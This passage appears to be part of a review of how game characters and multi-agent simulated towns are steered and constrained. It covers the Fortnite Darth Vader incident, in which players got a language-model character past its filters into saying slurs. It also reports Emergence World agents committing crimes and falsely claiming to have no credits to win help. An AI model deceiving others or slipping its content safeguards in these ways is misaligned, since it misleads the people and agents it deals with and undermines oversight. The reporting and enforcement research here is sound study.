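| | Followed fully | Followed in part | Not followed |
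|---|---|---|---|
| Towards another character | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Alone | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The researchers counted a partial result as a success if it went in the right direction, and by that standard 26 of the 30 whispers worked. All 20 whispers towards other characters met the standard, though a sample of that size is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The researchers also replaced five of these whispers with their opposites in the same situation, such as challenging someone instead of complimenting them, and the behaviour changed direction all five times. This is good evidence that the whisper, and not just the situation, caused the result.

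Acts performed alone scored lower because the list of 30 behaviours is short. Dialogue can make up for a poorly chosen gesture, but a solo act depends on a single match from the list. A menu of the 30 behaviours would always give the player the one she chose, and it would show her what is possible before she asks for something else. The game already lets players trigger some behaviours directly. The researchers did not compare whispers with such a menu or with watching alone, so the results show that soft steering is workable, but not that players are better off with it.

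The test also measures only whether the character follows a hint. Soft steering should influence the character but still leave it something to decide. The judge marked one whisper as only partly followed because the character had softened it too much. If that character was supposed to be gentle, it may have been right to soften the whisper to fit its personality.

Two long-term players the team interviewed wanted different things from their characters. One saw the character as a version of themselves and found it "inauthentic" when it said things they wouldn't say. The other called the character "my child" and insisted that its personality stay the same. Stronger steering would probably suit the first player better than the second. The interviews helped the team define the problem but did not test the finished controls, and two people are too few to show which preference is more common.

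### Directed action and autonomous emotion in AlphaWolf

A group at the MIT Media Lab had measured both sides of this trade-off about 25 years earlier. *Leashing the AlphaWolves*, by Tomlinson, Downie and colleagues, describes how visitors to the 2001 SIGGRAPH computer graphics conference could each direct a wolf pup on a screen. When a visitor howled, growled, whined or barked into a microphone, the pup did the same. A mouse click sent the pup to a place or to another wolf. Three visitors played at once, and their pups shared a pack with three adult wolves controlled entirely by the computer.

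The pup always obeyed, but the program controlled its emotions. Each pup had a single dominance number from 0 to 1, which fell when another wolf growled at it and rose when another wolf submitted to it. The pup remembered how it had felt about each wolf and returned to that feeling when they met again.

If a visitor tells a timid pup to growl at a wolf that has bullied it, the pup growls, but it also crouches, flattens its ears and tucks its tail. The pup runs to carry out an order that suits its feelings and walks otherwise. This slightly rewards visitors for staying in character, because a reluctant pup takes longer to arrive. After about 15 seconds without instructions, the pup starts making its own choices.

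To find out whether direction spoiled the illusion, Tomlinson and colleagues showed 32 people a short film about real wolves. Each person then directed a grey pup in two sessions and only watched in a third, in random order. Afterwards they rated each session from 1 to 7:

| | Directing | Watching |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the grey pup | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Control over the white pup | 4.5 | 1.0 |
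| Control over the black pup | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Social behaviour like that of real wolves | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Submissive behaviour like that of real wolves | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Dominant behaviour like that of real wolves | 4.8 | 5.5 |

People felt much more in control, and the wolves seemed only a little less real. Only the drop in dominant behaviour was statistically clear. That fits the system's design, which let a visitor make a weak pup growl at a strong one, something a real pup would rarely do.

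Participants also had to give the grey pup particular relationships with its two siblings, such as dominating one and submitting to the other. They succeeded in 93.8 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They could not set the pup's feelings directly, but they could make it growl or whine until its feelings changed to match. The pup's emotional autonomy therefore affected how each act looked but left participants with considerable power over the outcome. Film animators found it much harder to get the outcome they wanted from an army, but there were only three pups, and each wolf's emotional state was a single number.

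The study shows that a character can obey completely and still look as if it has a will of its own. It doesn't show that the split between action and emotion kept the wolves believable, because nobody rated a version in which the pups obeyed without any feelings. The split also makes resistance easy to read. Players can see from a pup's cringe that it dislikes the order, but when a player's whisper comes out softened, they can't tell whether the character disagreed or the system made a mistake.

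Kotoko's game could borrow this idea by letting an owner choose the act and the language model choose the tone. But tone can change what words mean, which it can't do with a wolf's few sounds. If an owner makes a reluctant character apologise, the model may write an apology so sarcastic that it counts as an insult.

### Darth Vader in Fortnite

In May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to *Fortnite*, a popular shooting game. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and speak to him aloud. According to Kotaku, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his answers, and ElevenLabs software produced the speech in a copy of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones, who had died, voiced Vader in the films. Disney said the companies had worked closely with his family.

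Vader was swearing within hours. A streamer asked him about food and used an expletive, and he repeated it before telling her that "such vulgarity does not become you". The answer suited the character, since a stern commander might disapprove of swearing. An instruction to discourage bad language would have produced much the same reply, so only a rule about the words themselves would have caught the expletive.

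According to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*, Epic told reporters that it had pushed a fix within 30 minutes. It soon needed a second fix, because Vader appeared to use an anti-gay slur in another clip. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* quotes Epic's explanation that he was responding to a question about carcinogens, presumably because the word is also British slang for a cigarette. Epic fixed that too, but Kotaku reported that players kept finding ways to make him say slurs after the first patch.

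Epic's team had written instructions and filters for Vader before launch, and someone who examined the game's files found bans on subjects including sex, politics and negative remarks about bodies. Children could talk to him only if a parent had turned the feature on. These controls did not cover everything that players would try. Some of his answers broke no rule but could still have annoyed a business partner. For example, when a player agreed that the officially licensed Jeep in the game was less inspiring than expected, Vader replied that he saw "little purpose in it".

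One of Epic's controls limited how many times a player could try to make Vader break his rules. If she kept trying, he would leave the squad, and she could not recruit him again in that session. This limit suits an impatient villain and works without anyone predicting what the player will say. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, a player who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one bad answer. If Vader leaves after five attempts, her chance is only about 10 per cent. The game still has to detect that she is provoking him.

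Limits per player also do little to reduce the total number of bad answers. If 1,000 players make five attempts each at the same odds, they will get about 100 bad answers, and one recording is enough to make the news. Mian and colleagues describe a game with a million daily players who each have 50 exchanges with its characters. Even if only one answer in a million were unacceptable, the game would produce 50 unacceptable answers a day.

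Kotoko's list of behaviours would not have helped, since Vader's trouble came from his words, not his actions. Kotoko's characters also write their own dialogue, and *Bounded Autonomy* describes a check for repeated lines but no content filter. One of the systems that Mian and colleagues reviewed is stricter. A language model writes several versions of each line before the game's release, and a simple program chooses among the approved ones during play. This method would have prevented Vader from surprising Epic with a slur, but it would also have prevented him from giving his opinion of a Jeep unless a writer had expected the question.

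Epic kept the open conversation and added more limits. In its summary of its 2025 developer event, Epic said it would share the technology and its lessons from Vader with people who build their own games inside *Fortnite*. Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced the tool for testing in April 2026. Creators describe a character in ordinary language, and Epic adds its own safety layers. Creators may not make characters who act as romantic partners or give medical advice, and Epic can ban creators who deliberately bypass its filters.

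Creators could publish games with these characters from 30 July. Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026) says that some of the company's own characters now have voices and personalities that creators cannot edit. The company also warned that it might limit how often players can use the feature, to manage demand rather than to prevent abuse. If a player reports something a character said, Epic Games receives a text record of the exchange and uses it to improve the safeguards. Players who got the Vader character to misbehave helped in a similar way by posting their clips.

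The new tool also lets a conversation change the game. A creator can define a typed output, such as the status of a mission, which the model fills in and the game's code then acts on. Epic Games gives the example of a player who wants to enter a tournament. The city gates open if she reaches a certain level and convinces a character that she is worthy. The model judges whether she is worthy, so an undeserving player may pass that test with flattery. But a creator can have ordinary code check her level, and then nothing she says will get her past that requirement.

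## Stated rules and enforced rules in simulated societies

The city gate in Epic Games' example has one condition that code checks and another that a language model judges. A town of generative agents can also have both kinds of rule. Agents that live together for days encounter each rule thousands of times and see how others treat it, so a weak rule has many chances to fail. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) told their agents the law and let them choose whether to obey. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the same town, punished crimes in some runs, and had the software block them in others.

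### A town with laws but no working police

Akkil and colleagues work at Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous systems for businesses. Each of their towns has ten agents and more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. The weather matches New York's. The agents have more than 120 tools and access to live news and the internet. Each published run lasted 15 days.

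Earlier simulations were much shorter. Smallville ran for two game days. In Project Sid (2024), as Hyland-Wood and colleagues summarise it, the company Altera put up to about 1,000 agents into the building game *Minecraft* and observed specialised jobs, taxation and the spread of a religion. The run lasted four hours, or 12 days in the game.

Before every turn in Emergence World, the harness gives the agent information about its location, the agents nearby, its memories and how well it has met four needs: knowledge, self-care, energy and influence. Energy drains constantly, and an agent dies when it runs out. To recharge, agents must go home and spend credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant.

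The town starts with a constitution of five articles. Any agent can propose a change, which passes if 70 per cent of all agents support it. In a full town, the proposer needs the support of six others. The agents can also vote to move credits, remove an agent or create a new one. A separate language model, the town hall administrator, carries out these decisions.

The agents' instructions describe violence and theft as crimes, and the arson tool's description does the same for arson. But Akkil and colleagues also supplied tools for punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings, because they wanted to create moral dilemmas. The instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to regain influence, then add that "Physical violence is criminal". The arson tool's description includes the line "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos",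 which an agent playing an angry character could take as permission. One agent, Anchor, is a conflict mediator instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations.

Agents could report crimes at the police station, but the reports had no effect. The software did enforce other rules in the same town. For example, agents could use the research tools only inside the library, whatever they wrote or wanted. Any agent at the library could also set the building on fire.

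### Five towns with the same laws

Akkil and colleagues gave five towns the same roles, laws, tools and starting credits, and varied only the language model. Four towns ran on one model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's own summary, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The paper counts punches, thefts and fires as crimes if they succeeded.

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
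|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | 0 |
| All four models | 352 | 3 | 15 |

Hyland-Wood and colleagues studied the published logs and found that the deaths in the Grok town appeared to come from lack of energy. Some agents died with credits they could have spent on recharging. The crime rates don't support the conclusion that violence destroyed the town. Its ten agents committed 183 crimes in four days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Gemini agents committed crimes at about the same rate (683 over 150 agent-days), and all of them survived.

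The GPT-5-mini agents died the same way, though they committed almost no crime. Angelo (2026) writes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* that they forgot to prioritise their own survival. They made only two proposals, according to Gizmodo, and voted on neither. Yet every agent's instructions included a warning in capital letters that it would die if its energy ran out. A written instruction can fail even when the agent's survival depends on following it.

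The mixed town showed that an agent's neighbours can affect whether it obeys the law. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade intimidated Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions.

Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. Kade's case fits this definition, although retaliating against one arsonist is different from picking up a general habit of crime.

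Their evidence for drift in the other direction is weaker. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town, perhaps because most of their neighbours there were law-abiding. But part of the drop may come from the roles that Grok happened to get. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and Anchor, whose instructions call for confrontation, ran on Gemini.

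Even a law that passed did not always change the town. The agents in the mixed town voted to create a new resident called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented. The surviving agents wrote a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux, who never appeared.

### How much the comparison can show

Akkil and colleagues ran each set-up several times and found the same general outcome each time. But they published figures for only one run per town, and they don't say how many runs there were or how much the numbers varied. Some of the counts also disagree. The offences they list for the mixed town add up to 237, not the 352 they report, and they give both 28 and 56 as the number of fires Flora set.

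The ranking of the towns is weak evidence about today's models, because the models used were not equally strong and newer ones have since replaced them. Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini were cheap versions that their makers sold alongside more capable models.

The crime counts also depend on what the designers put into the town. The agents could burn the library only because the designers gave them an arson tool. A model playing an angry character may be acting as it would in a game, and might act differently where the damage is real.

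Emergence AI began a second season on 29 June 2026 with the same roles, three more model families and unexpected shocks, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). 华尔街见闻's Chinese news summary of the results, *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票"杀死"同类*, describes agents that accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. If the software carries out every successful vote, one convincing lie can be enough to get an innocent agent deleted.

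### Peace and variety in the Claude town

The Claude town had no crimes or deaths, but its agents agreed with each other suspiciously often. Of the 332 votes they cast on 58 proposals, 98 per cent were in favour. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation*, wondered whether every law was sensible or the town resembled East Germany. Emergence AI itself saw a "rubber-stamp dynamic". Voters in the Gemini town rejected 27 per cent of 26 proposals.

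The voting rule may exaggerate how much the agents agreed. A proposal passed automatically at the sixth yes vote, so up to three of the other nine agents never had to vote. But a regular opponent would still have cast many no votes. If the nine agents voted in random order, one who always voted no would vote before the sixth yes on about 39 of the 58 proposals, yet the whole town cast only about seven no votes.

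The agents had instructions to weigh the pros and cons of each proposal and not simply vote for everything. They seem to have followed these instructions less faithfully than the ban on violence, though they may have supported some proposals because the proposals were good.

Other measures show whether the town was varied in daily life. Agents could label their relationships with each other, choosing from 20 kinds such as collaborator, rival or best friend. Simpson's index gives the chance that two labels drawn at random are different:

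D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of relationships with label i. If a town uses two labels equally often, D is 0.5, and with five it is 0.8. These are the results for the three towns that had survivors:

| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog and billboard posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |
| Kinds of relationship used | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Simpson's index | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Buildings that at least three agents visited | 88% | 94% | 100% |
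| Lawful tools that at least three agents used | 73% | 77% | 82% |

The Claude town came last on every measure, but usually not by much. Its agents wrote nearly as many posts as those in the Gemini town and added more articles to their constitution than the other four towns combined. The clearest gap is in the kinds of relationship, and peace may explain some of it, since an agent that nobody has robbed has less reason to call anyone a rival. The town therefore seems to have lost more disagreement than activity.

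Emergence AI suggests a general tension between creativity and stability, because the Gemini town had the richest conversation and the most crime. Five towns are too few to establish this, and agents in the mixed town published more posts than those in the Gemini town while committing about half as many crimes.

The Claude agents were peaceful but not always honest. Some who still had credits told their neighbours that they had none and would soon shut down. Akkil and colleagues checked these pleas against payment records and confirmed 18 false ones, more than in any other town. However, they counted one plea sent to five neighbours as five, and the Claude town lasted much longer than some others. The Grok town had four confirmed cases in about four days, nearly the same daily rate as the Claude town.

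Since all five towns had the same written laws, the laws can't explain why only one town was peaceful. To find out what enforcement adds, researchers need to keep the model the same and change how the laws are enforced.

### CoordX World

Hyland-Wood and colleagues did this in a smaller town called CoordX World. Emergence AI had not released the program behind its own town, so the researchers rebuilt it from the published instructions, roles, constitution and logs. CoordX World has ten agents, 25 places and 39 tools, four of which are for crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing and arson. Each agent takes one turn per game hour, and a run lasts two or three game days.

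All the agents ran on a newer version of Grok, because the researchers wanted a hard case. They fixed their hypotheses and rules in writing before the first main run of each study, and published these documents with the results of all 79 main runs. They had designed the technology they were testing, so they had an interest in the outcome.

That technology, CoordX, handles a crime in these steps:

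1. The language model asks to use a tool, such as the one for stealing.
2. The software turns the request into a signed entry in a record, so that everyone can later verify who made it.
3. A short set of formal rules, called a type, determines whether the entry is valid. It can take into account which tool the agent wants, who is asking and how often the agents have used the tool before.
4. If the entry is valid, the game engine carries out the act. If not, the software refuses it and nothing happens in the town.

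The researchers switched parts of this process on and off to compare six kinds of town:

| Town | What happens when an agent tries to commit a crime |
|---|---|
| No enforcement | The engine carries it out |
| Record only | The engine carries it out and keeps a signed record |
| Refusal | The software blocks it |
| Quota | The engine carries it out until the town reaches a limit, then the software blocks it |
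| Penalty with uncertain proof | The engine carries it out, and a report sometimes leads to a penalty |
| Penalty with certain proof | The engine carries it out, and any report that matches the signed record leads to a penalty |

When proof was uncertain, the researchers based the chances of proving each offence on crime statistics from New South Wales, Australia: 49 per cent for intimidation, 30 for punching, 21 for theft and 6.5 for arson. The agents' instructions truthfully described how their own town worked.

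### Blocking crimes

The first study had three runs of each kind of town except those with penalties. Towns without enforcement averaged 12 crimes and towns with only a record averaged nine, but the runs varied so much that this difference means little. A signed record doesn't restrain anyone unless somebody uses it. In the towns with refusal, the software blocked all 87 crimes that agents attempted over the three runs.

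But one of those three towns still collapsed, again from lack of energy, with only three agents alive. For the next study, the researchers had the software recharge an agent automatically if its energy reached zero and it still had credits. They also added warnings and made each recharge more effective. After these changes, all five towns with refusal remained stable, meaning at least half the agents survived, crime stayed within its limit and someone voted on the last day. No other kind of town was stable in every run.

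A ban cannot ensure that agents eat. In the village with one loaf, some agents could still go without food despite limits on theft and violence. CoordX World's automatic recharge makes an agent eat, but only if the agent can pay.

The quotas also worked, and no town exceeded them. The researchers set them by taking the rates at which Australians become victims of each crime and multiplying those rates by up to 100. A game developer could use this method to allow an occasional burglary without risking a crime wave. But in one run the agents used up their quota for intimidation and moved on to punching, so a developer has to set a limit for every kind of harm that matters.

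### Punishing crimes

The researchers then made crime more profitable and tested penalties. These are the totals over five runs of each kind:

| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalty with uncertain proof | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Penalty with certain proof | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

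Total crime was higher with penalties than without them, and Anchor was responsible for nearly all of it. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, in line with its instructions. Among the other nine agents, the number of crimes fell from 39 to 18 with uncertain proof and to 9 with certain proof. This suggests that penalties can deter agents with no special reason to offend, but the numbers are small.

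Few agents reported crimes, because they had to walk to the police station. When the researchers let them report from anywhere, the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. When the proof was certain, 92 per cent of reports succeeded, compared with 42 per cent when it was not. There were 118 crimes with certain proof and 154 without it.

Anchor received 54 of the 57 penalties in those runs. After half of all penalties, the same agent committed another crime within about one game hour. Anchor kept its crime tools after every penalty, whereas the guards in *Oblivion* could stop a thief by killing him.

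An agent that weighs gains against losses should avoid a crime only if

chance of a report × chance of proof × penalty > gain

Intimidating someone gained an agent 80 points of influence, and a proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was 0.33 × 0.486 × 210 ≈ 34 points with uncertain proof and 0.33 × 210 ≈ 69 with certain proof. Both losses were smaller than the 80-point gain. With certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of intimidations for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

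Better odds would probably not have deterred Anchor, which pursued conflict more than points. A penalty that removed its crime tools for a day would have worked regardless of its goals. Reporting was also risky, since offenders committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported them.

The effect of certain proof is also hard to separate from the effect of telling agents about it. Only the agents in those towns read that "a reported crime is always proven", and that sentence alone may have discouraged some of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge this.

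### When the host cheats

In all these runs, one trustworthy program checked every action, kept the only log and judged every report. The researchers concede that an ordinary guard program and a central log could have done the same. CoordX is meant for agents whose owners don't trust each other, so in the last study the researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations.

In some towns, the organisation that owned Anchor ran the whole platform. In others, each organisation ran its own checks, and an act went ahead only if the programs of both other organisations accepted it. The researchers also wrote a script for cheating. The dishonest organisation let its own agents commit crimes, deleted the evidence from its log and filed false reports against innocent agents. Each kind of town had five runs:

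| | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | None filed |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Separate checks, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Separate checks, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host therefore worked as well as the shared system. When the host cheated, the other agents did little to protect themselves. Agents from the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, but the host upheld none. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation.

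Separate checks worked against this script, but they also gave each organisation a veto. A dishonest organisation could block lawful acts by its rivals' agents, including recharging, until those agents died. The researchers did not test this, because their script had the cheating organisation apply the rules honestly to everyone else's agents. The agents also had no way to attack the software itself.

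### What enforcement cost

The software took away only four of the 39 tools, and the agents rarely tried to use those four. In the second study's five towns with refusal, the software blocked 37 attempts, 36 of them by Anchor. If all ten agents had survived, they would have had 3,600 turns in those runs, so the blocked attempts affected about 1 per cent of them.

How much variety law-abiding agents lost is unknown. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure it, and they did not compare posts or relationships as Akkil and colleagues had. The towns with refusal passed the test for continued voting, but it required only one vote on the last day.

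A complete ban on crime makes some stories impossible. Kade could not have threatened the arsonist or stolen from it, though nobody could have burned Kade's home either. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the town. A crime drama needs some crimes, so a quota would suit it better than a ban.

### Three kinds of rule

The baker's loaf shows what each kind of rule needs in order to work:

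| Rule | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The agents read that theft is a crime | Every agent must choose to obey at every opportunity |
| A thief pays a fine | Someone must report and prove the theft, the fine must exceed the gain, and the thief must care about the fine |
| The software lets the loaf change hands only by sale or gift | The developer must have anticipated the act, the software must recognise it, and whoever runs the software must be honest |

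Even very obedient agents will occasionally break a stated rule, given enough opportunities. The two Claude agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, or about one in 2,700. At that rate, ten agents with 4,000 actions each would commit about 15 crimes. That may be acceptable for petty theft in a game, but not for an act that would ruin the plot if it happened once.

Penalties leave the most room for choice, because an agent can still decide to commit a crime and accept the penalty. They are useful when a developer wants crime to be possible but rare, and when the agents have something to lose. They work poorly for protecting a character who is essential to the story, because the penalty comes after the damage.

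Making an act impossible is the strongest protection, but it works only for acts that software can recognise. Software can block every use of the stealing tool, but it can't reliably tell whether a message is misleading. To deal with lies, the developer has to rely on the agents' honesty or make the truth easier to see. The agents in Emergence World saw only a rough range for each neighbour's credits. If the software attached the sender's exact balance to every plea for help, neighbours could see when an agent falsely claimed to have nothing.

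## Measuring control and naturalism, and testing for surprises

A developer can measure a limit's effects by running the same group with and without it. The crimes or broken plots it prevented are usually easy to count. Whether the characters also became duller is harder to tell, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Mian and colleagues found no shared benchmark for believability in their review of language-model characters, and only 12 of the 42 papers they reviewed gave enough technical detail for others to reproduce the work.

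### Four indicators of control and freedom

Clerc and colleagues developed measures to compare the stricter directors they tested on *Little Red Riding Hood*. They describe a story as states joined by transitions. A state is everything true in the story's world at one moment, such as where the wolf is and whether he is alive. A transition turns one state into the next, and is either a player's action or an event that only the director can trigger. At each step the player may propose an action, and the director accepts, ignores or replaces it.

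Four indicators, each from 0 to 1, summarise the result:

control = events / all transitions

freedom = proposals accepted / proposals made

author's intent = key points reached / key points in the story

robustness = runs that reach an ending / all runs

In an invented run of 20 steps, the player is looking for the skooma dealer's supplier. She proposes an action in 15 steps and does nothing in the other five. The director accepts nine of her proposals and fills the remaining 11 steps with events. The author marked four key points, and she reaches three.

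| Indicator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11 / 20 | 0.55 |
| Freedom | 9 / 15 | 0.60 |
| Author's intent | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |

Robustness needs more than one run. If eight out of ten players reach an ending, it is 0.8.

The control and freedom scores don't have to add up to 1, because players don't make a proposal at every step. A player who makes only two proposals and gets both has a freedom score of 1, even if the director chose the other 18 steps and has a control score of 0.9.

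### Three directors compared

The case study compared three directors: an open one that could write new actions, one limited to the author's list of actions, and a safe one that also blocked dead ends. A language model played the hunter 100 times with each director.

| | Open | List-only | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Control | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Author's intent | 0.42 | 0.61 | 1, by design |
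| Robustness | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1, by design |

The story's single key point is that the hunter has to kill the wolf while a swallowed victim is inside it. With the open director, he did this in 42 of the 100 runs.

Between the open and the list-only director, the indicators conflict as expected, with the player losing freedom and the story gaining. The safe director is harder to explain, because it has much more control than the list-only one but accepts more proposals. The averages suggest that this is because the control indicator, which counts only events, misses actions that the hunter performed without the player having proposed them. With the list-only director, 52 per cent of transitions were player actions, but it accepted only 11 per cent of proposals. If the researchers counted as they say they did, at least 41 per cent of all steps were therefore actions that the player had not proposed.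 The list-only director was probably stricter than the safe one, judged by how many steps the player chose.

Clerc and colleagues conclude that the most interesting compromises lie between the extremes, though they tested only these three directors. The safe director beats the list-only director on freedom, intent and robustness, so an author who values control only for its results has no reason to choose the list-only director. The author still has to choose between giving the player about half of what she asks for and having a story that always finishes.

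The figures are less exact than they look. A finishing rate of 41 per cent over 100 runs has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The researchers stopped when another run changed the averages by less than 0.005, which happened after about 100 runs. But the hundredth run can't change an average by more than 0.01, so a small change at that point doesn't show that the average is accurate.

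Clerc and colleagues stress that their indicators describe what happens in a run, not what players experience. The freedom score gives every proposal equal weight, so a director could accept nine requests to look out of the window, refuse one to shoot the wolf, and still score 0.9. The score would also rise if players stopped asking for things they expected the director to refuse.

The method also needs an explicit record of the world at every step. *AI Dungeon*, in which a model writes the story directly as text, keeps no such record, so somebody would have to reconstruct it. Simulated towns usually keep one, and a developer could measure freedom there as the share of attempted acts that the software carries out. That share would have been about 99 per cent in the CoordX World towns that blocked crime.

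### Asking people what they believe

These ratios can't show whether a character seems alive, so researchers usually ask people. Park and colleagues did this in 2023 by interviewing the agents of Smallville after two game days. They asked, for instance, what an agent would do if its breakfast were burning. A hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five answers to each question. Four came from versions of the program, and a paid worker playing the agent wrote the fifth. The researchers turned the rankings into TrueSkill ratings, a system that Xbox uses to rank players:

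| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full program | 29.9 |
| Without reflection | 26.9 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| Human worker | 23.0 |
| Without any stored memories | 21.2 |

With TrueSkill's default settings, these ratings imply that the full program would beat the version without reflection in about 69 per cent of comparisons, and the version without memories in about 93 per cent. The workers were not professional writers, so the result doesn't show that the program could outperform professional writers.

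All the versions drew on memories that the full program had collected. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate simulations would have diverged and been hard to compare. The design measures how much each part of the program improves an answer, but not how a whole town of agents would behave without reflection. Interviews also test what agents say, not what they do, and these agents had made mistakes in what they did, such as entering a bathroom that was already occupied.

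Some answers sounded convincing but were factually wrong. Isabella knew that her neighbour Sam was running for mayor, but she added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. A player might notice the mistake about Adam Smith, but could spot the one about Sam only by reading the agents' logs.

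The wording of a questionnaire matters too. *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (2025) used a standard believability questionnaire in a virtual-reality game with a suspect and a partner. The characters scored above 7.5 for behaviour and intelligence but only 6.16 for emotion and 5.74 for personality. The right answer to one question depended on which character the participant had in mind.

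Seeming human is also different from being good at the game. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, opponents trained purely by trial and error won 1.1 per cent of their matches against people, while those using behaviour trees won 13.3 per cent. Yet players picked the trained opponents as the most human-like more often than they picked the ones using behaviour trees.

Language models are cheaper judges than people, and several of the studies of directors relied on them. *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026) compared model and human ratings of interactive stories. The two agreed on the best storytelling model but often disagreed about those in the middle. They differed most on the user's experience. People also gave higher marks for surprise, probably because a player helps bring about a twist, whereas the model judge only reads about it afterwards. Model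 ratings are therefore useful for weeding out bad versions, but a developer choosing between two decent ones should ask players.

### Real crowds that look fake

A crowd in a film or game has to convince an audience, while one simulated to plan an evacuation has to move as real people would. Webster and Amos (2019) found in *A Turing Test for Crowds* that these aims can conflict.

The researchers took recordings of people crossing a university hall and simulated the same number of walkers with the same entrances and routes. Both crowds appeared on screen as dots with arrows, seen from above. They showed 384 students six pairs of clips and asked which crowd in each pair was real.

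Guessing would have given an average of three correct answers, but the students averaged 1.6. About 12 of them would have got all six right or all six wrong by chance, but 154 did, and most of those got all six wrong. They could tell the two kinds of clip apart but mistook the simulation for the real crowd. Their comments show that they did so because they expected real people to walk smoothly, keep their distance and have somewhere to go. The real people in the hall stopped, stood in groups, came close to one another and turned abruptly.

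Some of those abrupt turns may have been camera errors, which made real walkers flick between headings. The researchers added similar noise to the simulated crowd but could match it only by eye. Many of the students studied computing and may have learned from games what a crowd looks like. But the camera errors can't explain why viewers thought groups standing still looked fake.

*Trajeform* (2026) notes that the results of virtual crowd studies also vary with the viewers' experience and with details such as clothing and body animation. *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026) reduced one source of confusion by asking its 50 viewers separately about realism and about whether the mix of pedestrians suited the place.

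### Scores that hide bad behaviour

The alternative to asking viewers is to compare a simulated crowd with recordings of a real one. *Continuous Locomotive Crowd Behavior Generation* (2025) uses eight measures, including density, speed, collisions and variety. To measure variety, a program matches every simulated path to the recorded path it most resembles:

coverage = recorded paths matched at least once / all recorded paths

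If 100 simulated walkers all resemble the same 20 of 100 recorded people, coverage is 0.2. The program then swaps the two groups, repeats the calculation, and averages the two results.

*Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to several programs. In one set of tests, a rule-based program called ORCA had almost no collisions, but it was the least varied and its paths were the least like real ones. CrowdES, which learned from recordings, was the most varied but had the most collisions. Either program could therefore be judged the best on a single measure.

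Lee and colleagues also measured control. Their own program lets a user mark a zone that the crowd should avoid, and they calculate

compliance = 1 − time in the zone with control / time in the zone without it

If walkers spend 10 per cent of their time in the zone without the instruction and 1 per cent with it, compliance is 0.9. The program normally weighs the user's wish against a score for natural movement. When the researchers removed that score, compliance rose only from 0.82 to 0.86, but the collision rate tripled from 0.8 to 2.4 per cent. This is the clearest measurement of tighter control making a crowd move much worse for a small gain in compliance.

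Combining several measures into one number can hide such a problem. Silva, Knob and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Comparing Crowd Simulations*, rate evacuations by a harmonic mean, in which lower is better:

score = 5 / (1/T + 1/t + 1/d + 1/s + 1/w)

The score is the harmonic mean of T, t, d, s and w, which stand for total evacuation time, average evacuation time, density, slowness and distance walked, after adjustments for the building. If w is 0.5 and the others are all 2, the score is 1.25. If the last person then takes five times as long to get out, T rises to 10 but the score rises only to 1.39. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest values, so a low value for distance can hide the fact that somebody is trapped. The score also measures efficiency rather than naturalism, so a crowd that marched out in perfect order would do very well.

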